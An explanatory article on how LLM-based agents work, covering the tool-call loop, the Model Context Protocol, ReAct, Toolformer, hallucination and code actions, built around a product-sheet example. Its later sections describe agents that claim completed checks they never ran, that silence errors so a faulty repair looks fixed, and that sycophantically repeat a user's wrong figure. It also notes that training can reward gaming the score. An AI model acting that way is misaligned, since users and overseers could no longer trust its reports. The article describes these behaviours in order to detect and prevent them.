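# LLM-based agents that write, code, draw and model in 3D: what they need to act usefully and what can go wrong

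## What an LLM-based agent is and what parts it needs

An LLM-based agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by taking actions and using the results to decide what to do next. A chatbot asked about a broken program gives advice, while an agent with access to the program can open its files, edit them and run the tests, repeating this until the tests pass. Software development is the best-known use, but agents can also answer customers, fill in forms, lay out documents and build 3D models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* that early chatbots answered in a single pass, with no outside feedback to correct them along the way, whereas an agent acts on an environment and observes the result.

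An agent that writes, codes, draws and models in 3D needs only one of those four abilities, plus some way to act, to be complete, because of how the agent loop works.

### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) produces text one token at a time, each based on the text before it. A token is a word or a fragment of one, which the software represents as an integer. For example, "the cat sat on the " becomes six integers (Simon Willison, *How coding agents work*, 2026). The input text is called the prompt. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it has to resend the whole conversation each time it adds something.

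Each model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can use in one call. This limit covers both input and output, as OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026).

A model produces only tokens, so it can affect the world only if other software acts on its output. The developer lists some functions in the prompt, with their names and arguments. When the model outputs a correctly formatted request for one of them (a tool call), ordinary software (the harness) extracts the request and runs the function. In Willison's example, the prompt offers a function that looks up the weather in a city. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model outputs the function's name with "San Francisco" as its argument. The harness runs the function and puts the result, "61°, Partly cloudy", into the next prompt, and the model uses it to answer the user.

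An agent is a language model in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions and the results return to it. Engineers use the term loosely. Bolin sometimes uses "agent" for the harness alone, and Willison describes a coding agent as a harness for an LLM. This matters when something goes wrong, because "the agent refused to run the command" could mean that the model refused or that a rule in the harness blocked the call, and these problems need different fixes.

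### One turn of the loop

Suppose a small company wants a one-page product sheet for a desk lamp. A folder holds a spreadsheet of specifications, a photograph and last year's sheet. The agent has one tool that runs commands and another that opens image files.

The harness first assembles the input. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the input includes general instructions, a description of each tool, a note on what the sandbox allows (a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the effects of commands outside it), the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. Each item has a role that sets its priority, and system instructions rank above the user's. The model then generates text that is either a final reply or a tool call. In this example, it generates a command that lists the folder. The harness runs the command and appends the call and its output, three file names,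 to the input.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, counts that as one turn. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between the user's message and the final reply, which could include hundreds of tool calls, so a limit of twenty turns could allow far more tool calls under Bolin's definition.

On later turns the agent reads the spreadsheet, writes the sheet as a web page, converts the page to a PDF and opens an image of the result. The text runs onto a second page, so the agent shortens a paragraph, converts the page again and checks the new image. The model then produces a message saying that the sheet is ready, and the loop ends because that message contains no tool call. This rule doesn't check whether the sheet is correct, so the loop would end in the same way, with the same message, if the lamp's wattage came from the wrong row of the spreadsheet.

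The loop can also fail to stop. Anthropic's toolkit sets no default limit on turns or spending, and its documentation warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run long. The usual remedy is to cap turns or spending, but a cap can stop the agent before it finishes the work. In the documentation's example, in which the agent repairs three failing tests, a cap of two turns would have stopped it before it made the edit. A capped run returns an error code in the result, which a user who looks only at the files may well miss.

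The total input an agent processes grows quadratically with the number of model calls, because each call includes the earlier conversation. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each turn adds *k*, then *N* calls process *Np* + *kN*(*N* − 1)/2 input tokens in total. With 5,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more per turn (invented but modest figures), twenty calls process 290,000 tokens, although the last prompt has only 24,000. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth in the data that Codex sends. Caching keeps the growth in computation roughly linear, because the provider can reuse its earlier calculations as long as the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Changing the set of tools partway through breaks the match. When the conversation approaches the context window limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which lets the run continue but may lose a detail that a later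 step needs.

Some faults come from the tools. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a coding agent whose model made mistakes with relative file paths (paths that start from the current folder) once the agent had moved to another folder. Anthropic's engineers changed the tool to accept only full paths, and they report that the errors went away. They spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt.

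### Two lists of parts

Research surveys divide an agent by function. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists reasoning, memory, planning and tool use. *Fundamentals of Building Autonomous LLM Agents* (de Lamo Castrillo, Gidey and colleagues, 2025) lists perception, reasoning, memory and action. *LLM Agents* (2026), a preprint that covers more than two hundred works and has not yet been peer reviewed, merges planning with reasoning and adds coordination among several agents. These lists are more similar than they appear. For instance, "perception" and "tool use" overlap a good deal because most of what a software agent perceives comes back from a tool.

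Qi and colleagues also write their functions as a single loop. At step *t*, the agent has an observation *x*ₜ and a memory state *m*ₜ.

- It retrieves context from memory: *c*ₜ = φ(*x*ₜ, *m*ₜ).
- It reasons about what it has: *r*ₜ = *R*(*x*ₜ, *c*ₜ).
- It maps the goal *g*, together with *r*ₜ and *c*ₜ, to a plan of one or more actions, and draws the next action *u*ₜ from that plan, possibly with some randomness.
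- A tool executes *u*ₜ and returns an observation *o*ₜ.
- The memory takes in what happened: *m*ₜ₊₁ = ψ(*m*ₜ, *h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ = (*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *o*ₜ).

The equations are best read as a list of functions that some part of the agent has to perform, rather than as half a dozen separate pieces of software. Qi and colleagues do present an agent as a composition of specialised modules, but a plain agent such as the one that made the lamp sheet has far fewer parts. Its memory is the conversation so far, φ returns nearly all of that conversation, ψ appends the latest exchange, and a single model call produces the reasoning, the plan and the choice of action. *LLM Agents* finds that the field is moving further in this direction, as models take over work that the surrounding software used to do.

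Memory is the part that people most often insist should be a separate component. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, replies that the earlier steps of the conversation already serve as short-term memory, and that the most promising way to add long-term memory is through more tools. That seems right for a job the size of a product sheet, though dedicated methods for planning and memory start to become worthwhile on much longer jobs.

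The other list sorts the parts by kind of output: language, code, images and 3D models. None of the three surveys counts image or 3D generation among an agent's core components. De Lamo Castrillo and colleagues come closest in describing multimodal models, which handle more than text. They include an image generator as an output component for tasks that require pictures.

The lists overlap. A plan and a tool call are both language, and a tool call may contain a program. A picture can be the product the user asked for or an observation, as when the agent opened the image of its own page. A 3D model is usually a product. One common way to make it is procedural modeling, in which the language model writes a script that builds the object when run.

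### Whether an agent needs all four kinds of output

An LLM-based agent needs at least a language model and one way to act. The model writes the tool call, and without a way to act it would only generate text. An agent does not need to be able to write, code, draw and model in 3D. The weather example has a model, a tool, a loop and a goal, and the model produces only text. Customer support, which Anthropic names as one of the two most promising uses of agents, involves looking up orders, issuing refunds and updating tickets, none of which requires drawing.

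An agent can do without code, but code greatly widens what it can do through a single channel. A refund function lets an agent issue refunds, while a command line lets it do more or less anything that programs on that machine can do, including jobs nobody wrote a tool for. Willison ranks tools that execute code as the most powerful that coding agents have. Code can also stand in for a missing part. According to Anthropic's *Can Claude produce images?*, Claude does not generate photographs or illustrations, but it makes diagrams and charts by writing HTML and SVG, a text format for drawings. That would cover the layout of the lamp sheet and a drawing with the lamp's dimensions, though not a photograph of the lamp on someone's desk. The breadth of a command line also makes it risky, because an agent can use it to delete the folder.

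The longer list is useful when the result is visual. An agent without image input could still produce the lamp sheet, and it could catch the overflow by using a program to count pages. It would probably not notice a caption lying across the lampshade. A report of success is a warning sign if neither the agent nor a person has looked at the layout. Image input helps, but De Lamo Castrillo and colleagues note that most models still struggle with precise spatial relations and with counting objects.

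### Reading a picture and making one

"Multimodal" can mean that an agent reads images or that it produces them, and agents often have one ability without the other. When an agent reads a screenshot, the picture is converted into a form the model can process alongside text. Willison says that images become more token integers, with no separate step for text recognition. De Lamo Castrillo and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which an encoder converts the picture into numerical features and a second component aligns those features with the model's representation of text. Both accounts describe how a model takes in images, and a model that does so may still output only text.

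Making a picture takes a generator, such as a diffusion model, which forms an image by removing noise step by step. The generator can be separate from the language model. OpenAI's developer guide describes image generation as a tool that a request can include, and covers image analysis separately, as input to a model with vision. A builder can therefore pair a model that only reads images with a separate generator. Being able to read images doesn't imply being able to generate them, or vice versa.

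The table applies all this to five jobs. Its entries follow from the definitions above and do not come from any measurement.

| Job | Channel of action | Code | Reading images | Generating images | 3D output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order and issue a refund | Two or three narrow functions | No | No | No | No |
| Repair a failing test in a program | File editing and a command line | Yes | Only if the fault is visual | No | No |
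| Make a product sheet from supplied text and a photograph | Files and a command line | Yes, for the layout | Yes, to inspect the page | No | No |
| Enter invoices in an old program that has only a graphical interface | Clicks and keystrokes | Optional | Yes, unless the program exposes its screen as text | No | No |
| Build a 3D model of a lamp for a web shop | Modelling software that runs scripts | Yes, for the procedural route | Yes, to inspect renders | No | Yes |

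The render in the last row is a picture that software computes from the 3D model, so it needs no image generator. The agent might need one if the company had no photograph of its lamp, but someone should still ask whether an invented picture of a real product is acceptable.

### What counts as an agent, and when something simpler is better

There is no settled definition of "agent". In 1994, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge repeated a colleague's remark that the question embarrassed the field. Willison gathered 211 definitions on Twitter, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. In September 2025 he adopted the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which he thought engineers had more or less converged on by then. The next month, as Willison (2025) noted with some irritation, OpenAI's press material defined an agent as a system that can work independently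 on the user's behalf. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes agents from "agentic AI", which generally refers to several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the definition. If an agent is anything that works independently on a user's behalf, a script that emails invoices every Friday qualifies, even though it contains no model. Someone judging a product that its vendor calls an agent will learn more than the label tells them by asking what determines the system's next step and what makes it stop.

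Anthropic's engineers draw their main distinction between workflows and agents. A workflow follows a path that a programmer coded in advance, even if some steps call a model, while in an agent the model's outputs determine the path. De Lamo Castrillo and colleagues make the same distinction and insist that adding tools to a model does not by itself make it an agent. They also note that workflows often cannot adjust when a step goes wrong.

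Anthropic advises using the simplest arrangement that does the job. For many applications, a single model call with relevant documents and a few examples in the prompt is enough. A workflow suits a well-defined task in which every case follows the same steps. An agent suits open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but it takes more time and money and lets errors compound. If each of twenty steps succeeds 98% of the time and no failure is repaired, the whole run succeeds about two times in three. Real agents recover from some errors, so this estimate is pessimistic. The advice dates from December 2024 and is based on work with dozens of teams, not on a published comparison. Anthropic sells tokens, so advising customers to use fewer of them goes against its commercial interest, which may make the advice more credible. Models have improved a great deal since then, so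 agents are worth trying on more jobs, but not on those where a fixed workflow would do.

If the company in the lamp example only wants a paragraph of sales copy from a specification that it can paste into the prompt, one model call is enough. If it wants four hundred sheets from a clean spreadsheet, a fixed program should fill a template, call the model once per product for the copy and reject any text that is too long. An agent is the right choice when the facts for a single sheet are scattered across a folder of old documents, or for writing the fixed program that produces the four hundred sheets.

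## Language generation: choosing the next action

The model chooses an action through the same computation it uses to predict the next words, because the harness acts on any text the model writes in the tool-call format.

### The model as a distribution over actions

The usual notation comes from reinforcement learning, and Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, applied it to language models. At step *t* the agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), which is everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action. When the policy is a language model, an action is a string of tokens *y*₁ … *y*ₙ, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities:

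π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ) = *p*(*y*₁ | *c*ₜ) × *p*(*y*₂ | *c*ₜ, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *c*ₜ, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose the agent making the lamp company's product sheet needs the wattage of lamp L-204. The model might give probability 0.90 to a call that looks up L-204, 0.07 to a call that looks up L-240, and 0.03 to writing down a wattage without a lookup (the numbers are invented). If the software samples from this distribution, about one run in fourteen reads the wrong lamp, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Always taking the most probable token removes most of that variation, but if the wrong call is the most probable one, every run goes wrong. In both cases, 0.90 is the model's probability for the string given the context, which can differ from the probability that the call is correct.

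Yao and colleagues also let the model write text that isn't a command. They enlarged the set of actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all of language, and called an action in *L* a "thought". A thought has no effect outside the model, but it is added to the context and changes the probabilities at the next step. Once the context contains "I have the wattage and still need the height", a call that looks up the height becomes much more likely.

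### What each stage of training changes

Pretraining adjusts the model to minimise the average of −log *p*(*x*) over a large body of text, which makes real documents as probable as possible. A model with no further training continues documents, so after "Find the wattage of lamp L-204" it may well write another task, as if continuing a to-do list.

Instruction tuning keeps this objective but trains on examples that pair an instruction with a good response, including tool calls where appropriate. This makes the model more likely to do what the user asked instead of just continuing the text plausibly. Developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and training favours the kind they prefer. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes a side effect called sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with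 the user. If the user mentions in passing that the lamp uses 12 watts, a sycophantic agent may print 12 even though the spreadsheet has 9.

Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks scores a whole run, so nobody has to label the individual steps. If τ is the sequence of actions and observations and *R*(τ) is the score at the end, training maximises the expected value of *R*(τ). An early lookup that makes a correct answer possible becomes more probable because runs containing it tend to end well. The model also learns from its own mistakes, whereas demonstrations mostly show runs without any. Rewards can shape smaller habits too, and *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys those that discourage unnecessary tool calls. However, training favours whatever raises the score, including ways of gaming it.

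### One complete tool call

For a tool that reads the lamp catalogue, the description in the prompt could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_spec",
  "description": "Return one specification of one product.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "product_id": {"type": "string"},
      "field": {"enum": ["wattage", "height_mm", "weight_g"]}
    },
    "required": ["product_id", "field"]
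  }
}
```

The description helps the model to tell when the tool is suitable. The schema sets rules for the arguments that ordinary software can check. A model can start using a new tool from such a description alone, without retraining, as Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, point out. Here the model produces this call:

```json
{"name": "get_spec", "arguments": {"product_id": "L-204", "field": "power"}}
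```

The harness parses the text, confirms that it offered a tool named `get_spec`, and compares the arguments with the schema. The schema does not allow "power", so the harness doesn't run the tool. It returns an error instead: "field must be one of wattage, height_mm, weight_g". The error joins the context, where it makes a corrected call very likely. (An error that only said "invalid input" would leave the model guessing which argument was wrong.) The second call asks for "wattage", passes the checks and brings back a result:

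```json
{"product_id": "L-204", "name": "Arc desk lamp", "wattage": 9}
```

The context for the next decision now includes the 9. The sheet still lacks a height, so the most probable next action is to call the same tool again.

Some model providers can restrict generation to tokens that fit the schema. That would have prevented "power", but not a call for L-240, because L-240 is a valid string.

### The Model Context Protocol

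Connecting ten applications to ten services would take a hundred connectors if each pair needed its own. With a shared format it takes twenty, one for each application and one for each service. The best-known such format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. *MCP Is Growing Up* describes its purpose as connecting AI applications to tools, data and services (Jones, 2026).

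In an early Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the application is a host that can run several clients, each connected to one server that offers tools. The client requests the server's list of tools and receives descriptions much like the one above, which the harness places in the prompt. When the model outputs a call, the client sends the server a message with the method `tools/call`, the tool's name and the arguments. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, the name is "search" and the argument is "otters". The model receives descriptions of MCP tools and calls them in the same way as any other tool.

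The Model Context Protocol version dated 28 July 2026, now released on the protocol's blog, removed sessions, which could tie a client to the particular copy of a server that had opened them (Model Context Protocol, 2026, changelog). Each request now carries what the server needs to process it. If a server needs to keep information between calls, such as a half-finished order, it issues an identifier that later calls include as an ordinary argument. This makes servers easier to run, but the model may have to copy the identifier and could get it wrong. The release also helps with validation by allowing tool schemas to use the full 2020-12 version of the JSON Schema standard, according to the AI Alliance.

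MCP standardises how agents send calls to tools and receive results. It doesn't ensure that a tool matches its description, and text from someone else's server enters the agent's context and may contain an attack. Other protocols exist too. Sander and colleagues classify nine, including some that connect agents to one another, and find no universally accepted standard.

### ReAct, Toolformer and what replaced them

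Much of this is now built into commercial models. In 2022 and 2023, researchers were still working out how to get a language model to use a tool, and they tried two quite different approaches.

In ReAct, Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without changing its weights. The prompt contained a few worked examples in which a person had written out thoughts, actions and observations. For questions that required facts, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer. The researchers then removed parts of the examples to see which mattered.

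| Test | What it measures | Thoughts only | Actions only | Both (ReAct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, % exact match | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| Fever | Checking claims against Wikipedia, % correct | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text game, % success, best of six prompts | – | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop | Buying a product that meets a request, % success | – | 30.1 | 40.0 |

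ReAct's gains on the two factual tests are small, and on HotpotQA thoughts without any tool scored slightly higher. Combining ReAct with a vote over many tool-free answers gave the best results on both tests (35.1% on HotpotQA and 64.6% on Fever). The interactive tests are stronger evidence for ReAct. In ALFWorld it also beat BUTLER, a system trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, which reached 37%.

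How much the thoughts contribute to ReAct's success is open to dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the success in tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the problem, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected performance. ReAct's own results give this some support, since success ranged from 48% to 71% across six ALFWorld prompts that differed only in which two of three examples they included and in what order. But even the worst of the six beat the best actions-only prompt, which used the same examples without the thoughts, so the thoughts probably contributed something in that experiment.

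Toolformer changed the model itself. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted a model to learn when a tool is useful without people labelling thousands of cases. Their method had four steps:

- A language model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text, guided by a handful of examples for each tool.
- Software executed the calls and recorded the results.
- A filter kept a call only if it made the following words easier to predict. If *L*⁺ is the prediction loss with the call and its result, and *L*⁻ is the lower of the losses with no call and with a call but no result, the call stayed when *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ was at least a chosen threshold.
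- The researchers trained the model on the text with the surviving calls in place.

For instance, in a sentence about the length of the Nile, one call returned "6,853 km" just before the text gave that figure. The call scored 2.08 and was counted as useful.

Toolformer, a version of GPT-J trained to call tools, had 6.7 billion parameters, against 175 billion for GPT-3. With a calculator, it scored 40.4% on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, while GPT-3 scored 14.0%. With its tools switched off, it scored 14.8%, so most of the gain came from the calculator calls. On Natural Questions, where it could search Wikipedia, it scored 17.7%, below GPT-3's 22.6%. Schick and colleagues attribute this to a simple search engine and the model's inability to rephrase a failed query. Toolformer could make only one call per input and could not pass one tool's result to another, which rules out nearly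 everything an agent does. The method was also inefficient, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

Training on multi-step tasks has since replaced both methods in most agents. Toolformer's filter kept calls that made existing text more predictable, while reinforcement learning rewards calls that help get a task done, which allows chains of calls. ReAct's handwritten thoughts have given way to reasoning models, which learn in training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that, when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and reached 1. ReAct's own experiments had already suggested that training helps, since an 8-billion-parameter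 PaLM using ReAct and fine-tuned on only 3,000 successful runs beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter version. Agents today still run essentially the same loop of thought, action and observation.

### Invented facts

A language model can state something false in the same fluent style as something true. The field calls this hallucination. Kalai and colleagues trace it first to pretraining, with an argument that compares writing a valid statement with recognising one. Take a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model as a classifier by calling a statement valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. Then

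error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the second term is tiny, and pretraining tends to make δ small. If nothing in the training data separates the right date from the others, the classifier does badly and the generator must too. A related result says that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Facts that appear everywhere, such as the capitals of countries, cause little trouble.

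A finished product can still avoid hallucinating despite this bound. Kalai and colleagues note that a system with a database and a calculator that otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that finished models still hallucinate because of how they are scored. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate*, illustrates this with two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts it behind o4-mini.

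The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), an answer with probability *p* of being right has expected score *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of such instructions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

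*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a reply published in November 2026, tested whether models follow the stated threshold *t* or merely react to the wording, mainly in open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. At *t* = 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The result does not refute the argument about incentives, and it may not generalize to the largest models. But it undermines the common practice of writing "only answer if you are 90% sure" in an agent's instructions and assuming that the number has an effect. When Moon forced the same models to answer, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, so an agent that abstains 91% of the time withholds many correct answers.

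Models differ widely in how often they invent answers. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models received made-up names of bacterial species and a prompt that allowed "NA" as an answer. They invented a classification in 33.6% of cases overall, ranging from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. The test measures only how well models refrain from inventing answers, since a model that always replied "NA" would have had a perfect score without knowing anything about bacteria.

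A specific detail that appears in neither the tool results nor the user's request is a sign that the agent invented it. A harness can check for this by searching the log for the source of every number on the lamp sheet. The main remedy is to make the agent look facts up. In a hand-checked sample of HotpotQA failures, Yao and colleagues attributed 56% of the tool-free failures to hallucination and none of ReAct's. They attributed 23% of ReAct's failures to unhelpful search results and 47% to reasoning errors, including runs that kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Looking facts up also doesn't help when the source is wrong.

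When no source exists, the agent can generate two answers independently and abstain if they disagree. Kalai and colleagues found that this cut errors in all four models they tested. This method takes three model calls instead of one, and it misses any mistake the model makes consistently.

### Valid calls with wrong arguments

If the agent calls the tool with L-240 instead of L-204, the call still passes every check in the schema. The tool returns the correct wattage for L-240, and the agent copies it onto the sheet. A search for unsourced numbers misses the error because the number has a source.

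In one Toolformer example, a sentence reports that 85 patients (23%) went into hospital, and the model inserted a calculator call that divided 85 by 23. The call was well formed and the arithmetic was right, but the result, 3.70, is meaningless. Toolformer's filter rejected the call with a score of −0.02, below any threshold that Schick and colleagues used. An agent at work has no such filter, because it cannot compare its call with the text that is supposed to come next.

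The sign is an argument that doesn't match the request or any earlier result. Tools can make the mismatch easier to see. The catalogue tool above returns the product's name along with its wattage, so a call for the wrong lamp would return "Tall floor lamp" during a job about a desk lamp, and the model could detect the error. A tool that returned only "14" would hide it. The harness can also refuse any product number that has not appeared in the request or in a search result. This stops made-up numbers but doesn't stop the model from choosing the wrong one from a list. When a mistake would be costly, as with a refund to the wrong customer, the tool can require two details that must agree, such as an order number and a surname.

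Anyone measuring tool-call errors should count accepted calls with wrong arguments separately from rejected calls. Rejections are easy to report because a harness logs them automatically. Stricter schemas or constrained generation can bring rejections close to zero without reducing the rate of wrong arguments. Measuring that rate requires a set of tasks with known correct calls, or a person to read a sample of the logs.

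### Guesses about ambiguous requests

Suppose the user asks for a sheet for "the new lamp" and the catalogue contains two lamps added this month. The agent could ask which one the user means, but often it just picks one, and nothing in the finished sheet shows that there was a choice.

Kalai and colleagues' account of scoring also applies here, because most tests give no credit for asking for clarification. In their later article, three popular chatbots were asked "What does PGGB stand for?" with no context. Each confidently gave a wrong expansion, and none asked where the letters came from.

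An agent that asks about everything is of little use, so it should ask only when guessing would waste more time on average than the question takes. If its best reading of the request is right with probability *p*, a wrong reading wastes *W* minutes and a question takes *q* minutes, then it should ask when (1 − *p*)*W* > *q*. For example, if *p* = 0.8, redoing the sheet takes 30 minutes and a question takes two, guessing wastes six minutes on average, so the agent should ask. It probably shouldn't ask which of two shades of grey to use in a border.

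Getting a model to apply such a rule is difficult. In one test, Moon removed the hardest part by telling the model how likely its answer was to be correct, stating the threshold, and asking whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.037. It therefore seems safer to put the rule in the harness wherever the harness can detect the ambiguity. If a search for "new lamp" returns two products and the next call uses one of them, the harness can detect the guess from the log and require a question to the user before that call goes ahead. The agent also needs a tool for asking, and the tool's description should name the situations it is for, because Moon's models reacted strongly to having the option spelled out.

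Some requests are ambiguous even when a search wouldn't return multiple matches. For example, "make it more professional" can mean many things. In these cases, a simple remedy is for the agent to state its assumptions at the start of the job, when they are still easy to correct. This only works if the user reads them.

### Claims of completion without evidence

An agent generates its final message the same way it generates any other text, so it is very likely to end a job with a sentence like "I have checked all the specifications", whether or not it made the checks. A claim is suspect if the log has no matching event, or if the event came too early to support it. If the agent says that the tests pass, the log should show a test run after the last edit. If it says that it verified the lamp's specifications but the log shows only one call to `get_spec`, for the wattage, then the height and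 weight are unverified.

Scoring may encourage this too. Kalai and colleagues list SWE-bench, a well-known test of software repair, among the benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong. An agent that honestly reports that the bug is still there gets the same zero as one that submits a broken repair.

Some false claims begin earlier, when the agent loses track of what remains to be done. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with a version whose thoughts covered only the state of its surroundings and its immediate goal. That version often misjudged whether a subgoal was finished, and its best success rate in ALFWorld was 53%, compared with 71% for full ReAct. They attributed the errors to the agent not breaking down the overall goal. An agent can address this by keeping a written list of subgoals and updating it as it works.

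The harness can also treat finishing as an action with conditions. Instead of ending with a free-form message, the agent calls a `finish` tool whose required arguments include the output file and the identifier of a check. The harness rejects the call unless the file exists and the check ran after the last change and succeeded. It can then attach the check's output to the final message, so that the user doesn't have to rely on the model's description of it. For the lamp sheet, the check might compare every figure on the page with the catalogue entry for L-204. It would catch a wattage taken from the wrong row, but not an error in the catalogue entry itself.

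## Code generation: acting through programs

A tool call performs one operation that a developer prepared in advance. A code action is a program that the model writes and the harness runs, so one action can perform hundreds of operations.

### What a program can do in one action

Suppose the lamp company has a new web address, and its 200 product sheets, which are web pages in one folder, still show the old one. The agent could write this script:

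```python
from pathlib import Path

OLD, NEW = "www.old-lamps.example", "www.new-lamps.example"
sheets = list(Path("sheets").glob("*.html"))

for sheet in sheets:
    text = sheet.read_text(encoding="utf-8")
    if OLD in text:
        sheet.write_text(text.replace(OLD, NEW), encoding="utf-8")

done = sum(NEW in s.read_text(encoding="utf-8") for s in sheets)
print(done, "of", len(sheets), "sheets have the new address")
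```

The loop applies the change to every file. The condition skips any sheet that lacks the old address, and the variable `text` holds each sheet's text between steps, so the model never has to copy it. The last two lines count the results exactly, whereas a model counting 200 of them by reading could easily miss one. If the address changes again, the company can edit one line and rerun the script.

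A script can also read a spreadsheet, query a database, resize photographs or control any other application that has a programming interface. Agents build 3D objects this way too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, point out that agents can use existing Python packages instead of tools written by hand, and that most software already produces error messages an agent can use. They also expected models to be good at writing actions as code because pretraining data contains so much code.

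### Write, run, read the error, repair

Suppose the first run of the script stops with this message:

`UnicodeDecodeError: 'utf-8' codec can't decode byte 0xe9 in position 412`

The harness adds the message to the context. The message doesn't include the file's name, so a sensible next step is to write a short script that tries to read each sheet and prints the names of those that fail. The script finds one, which an older program saved in an encoding where that byte stands for "é". The agent adds a case that reads and saves such files in their own encoding, and runs the script again.

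The first run may have changed 36 sheets before it stopped. Rerunning is safe here because those sheets no longer contain the old address. If the script had raised every price by 5%, a rerun would have raised the prices on those 36 sheets a second time. Keeping the folder under version control, which stores earlier states of the files, lets the agent restore the originals before it starts again.

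The second run prints "193 of 200 sheets have the new address" and no error. The other seven sheets have the address in capital letters, so the script didn't find it. The interpreter reports an error only when it can't execute something, and this script ran. The agent can find the mistake because the script prints a count. If the last line had printed "Done", the seven sheets would probably have stayed wrong.

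Some repairs remove the error message without fixing the fault. The agent could have made the script skip any file that raises an error, and the run would have finished with one sheet untouched. A repair that skips, deletes or silences something may hide a fault, so a person or a second model should check it before accepting the result.

### The cost of 200 calls and of one script

The same job done with a separate editing call for each file costs far more. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose each call and its result add 250 tokens to the context, and the model reads the whole context again after every call. Leaving out the starting prompt, it reads 250 tokens after the first call, 500 after the second and 50,000 after the last:

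250 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 250 × 200 × 201 / 2 = 5,025,000 tokens

A script that works the first time adds a few hundred tokens, and the model reads them once before it writes its final reply. With one error and one repair, the total is still around a thousand tokens.

Caching makes the 5 million tokens cheaper, because only 50,000 of them are new and the rest can come from the cache. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the total cost is the same as for about 550,000 new tokens. That is roughly a ninth of the uncached price, but still hundreds of times the price of the script. Caching doesn't shorten the context, which fills up with 50,000 tokens of edits, and the user still waits for the model 201 times.

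The starting prompt makes the difference larger. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on reducing coding agents' token use, notes that MCP tool descriptions sit at the front of the prompt on every call, whether or not the agent uses the tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives an example in which 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens. Over 201 model calls, that would add about 11 million tokens, mostly cached.

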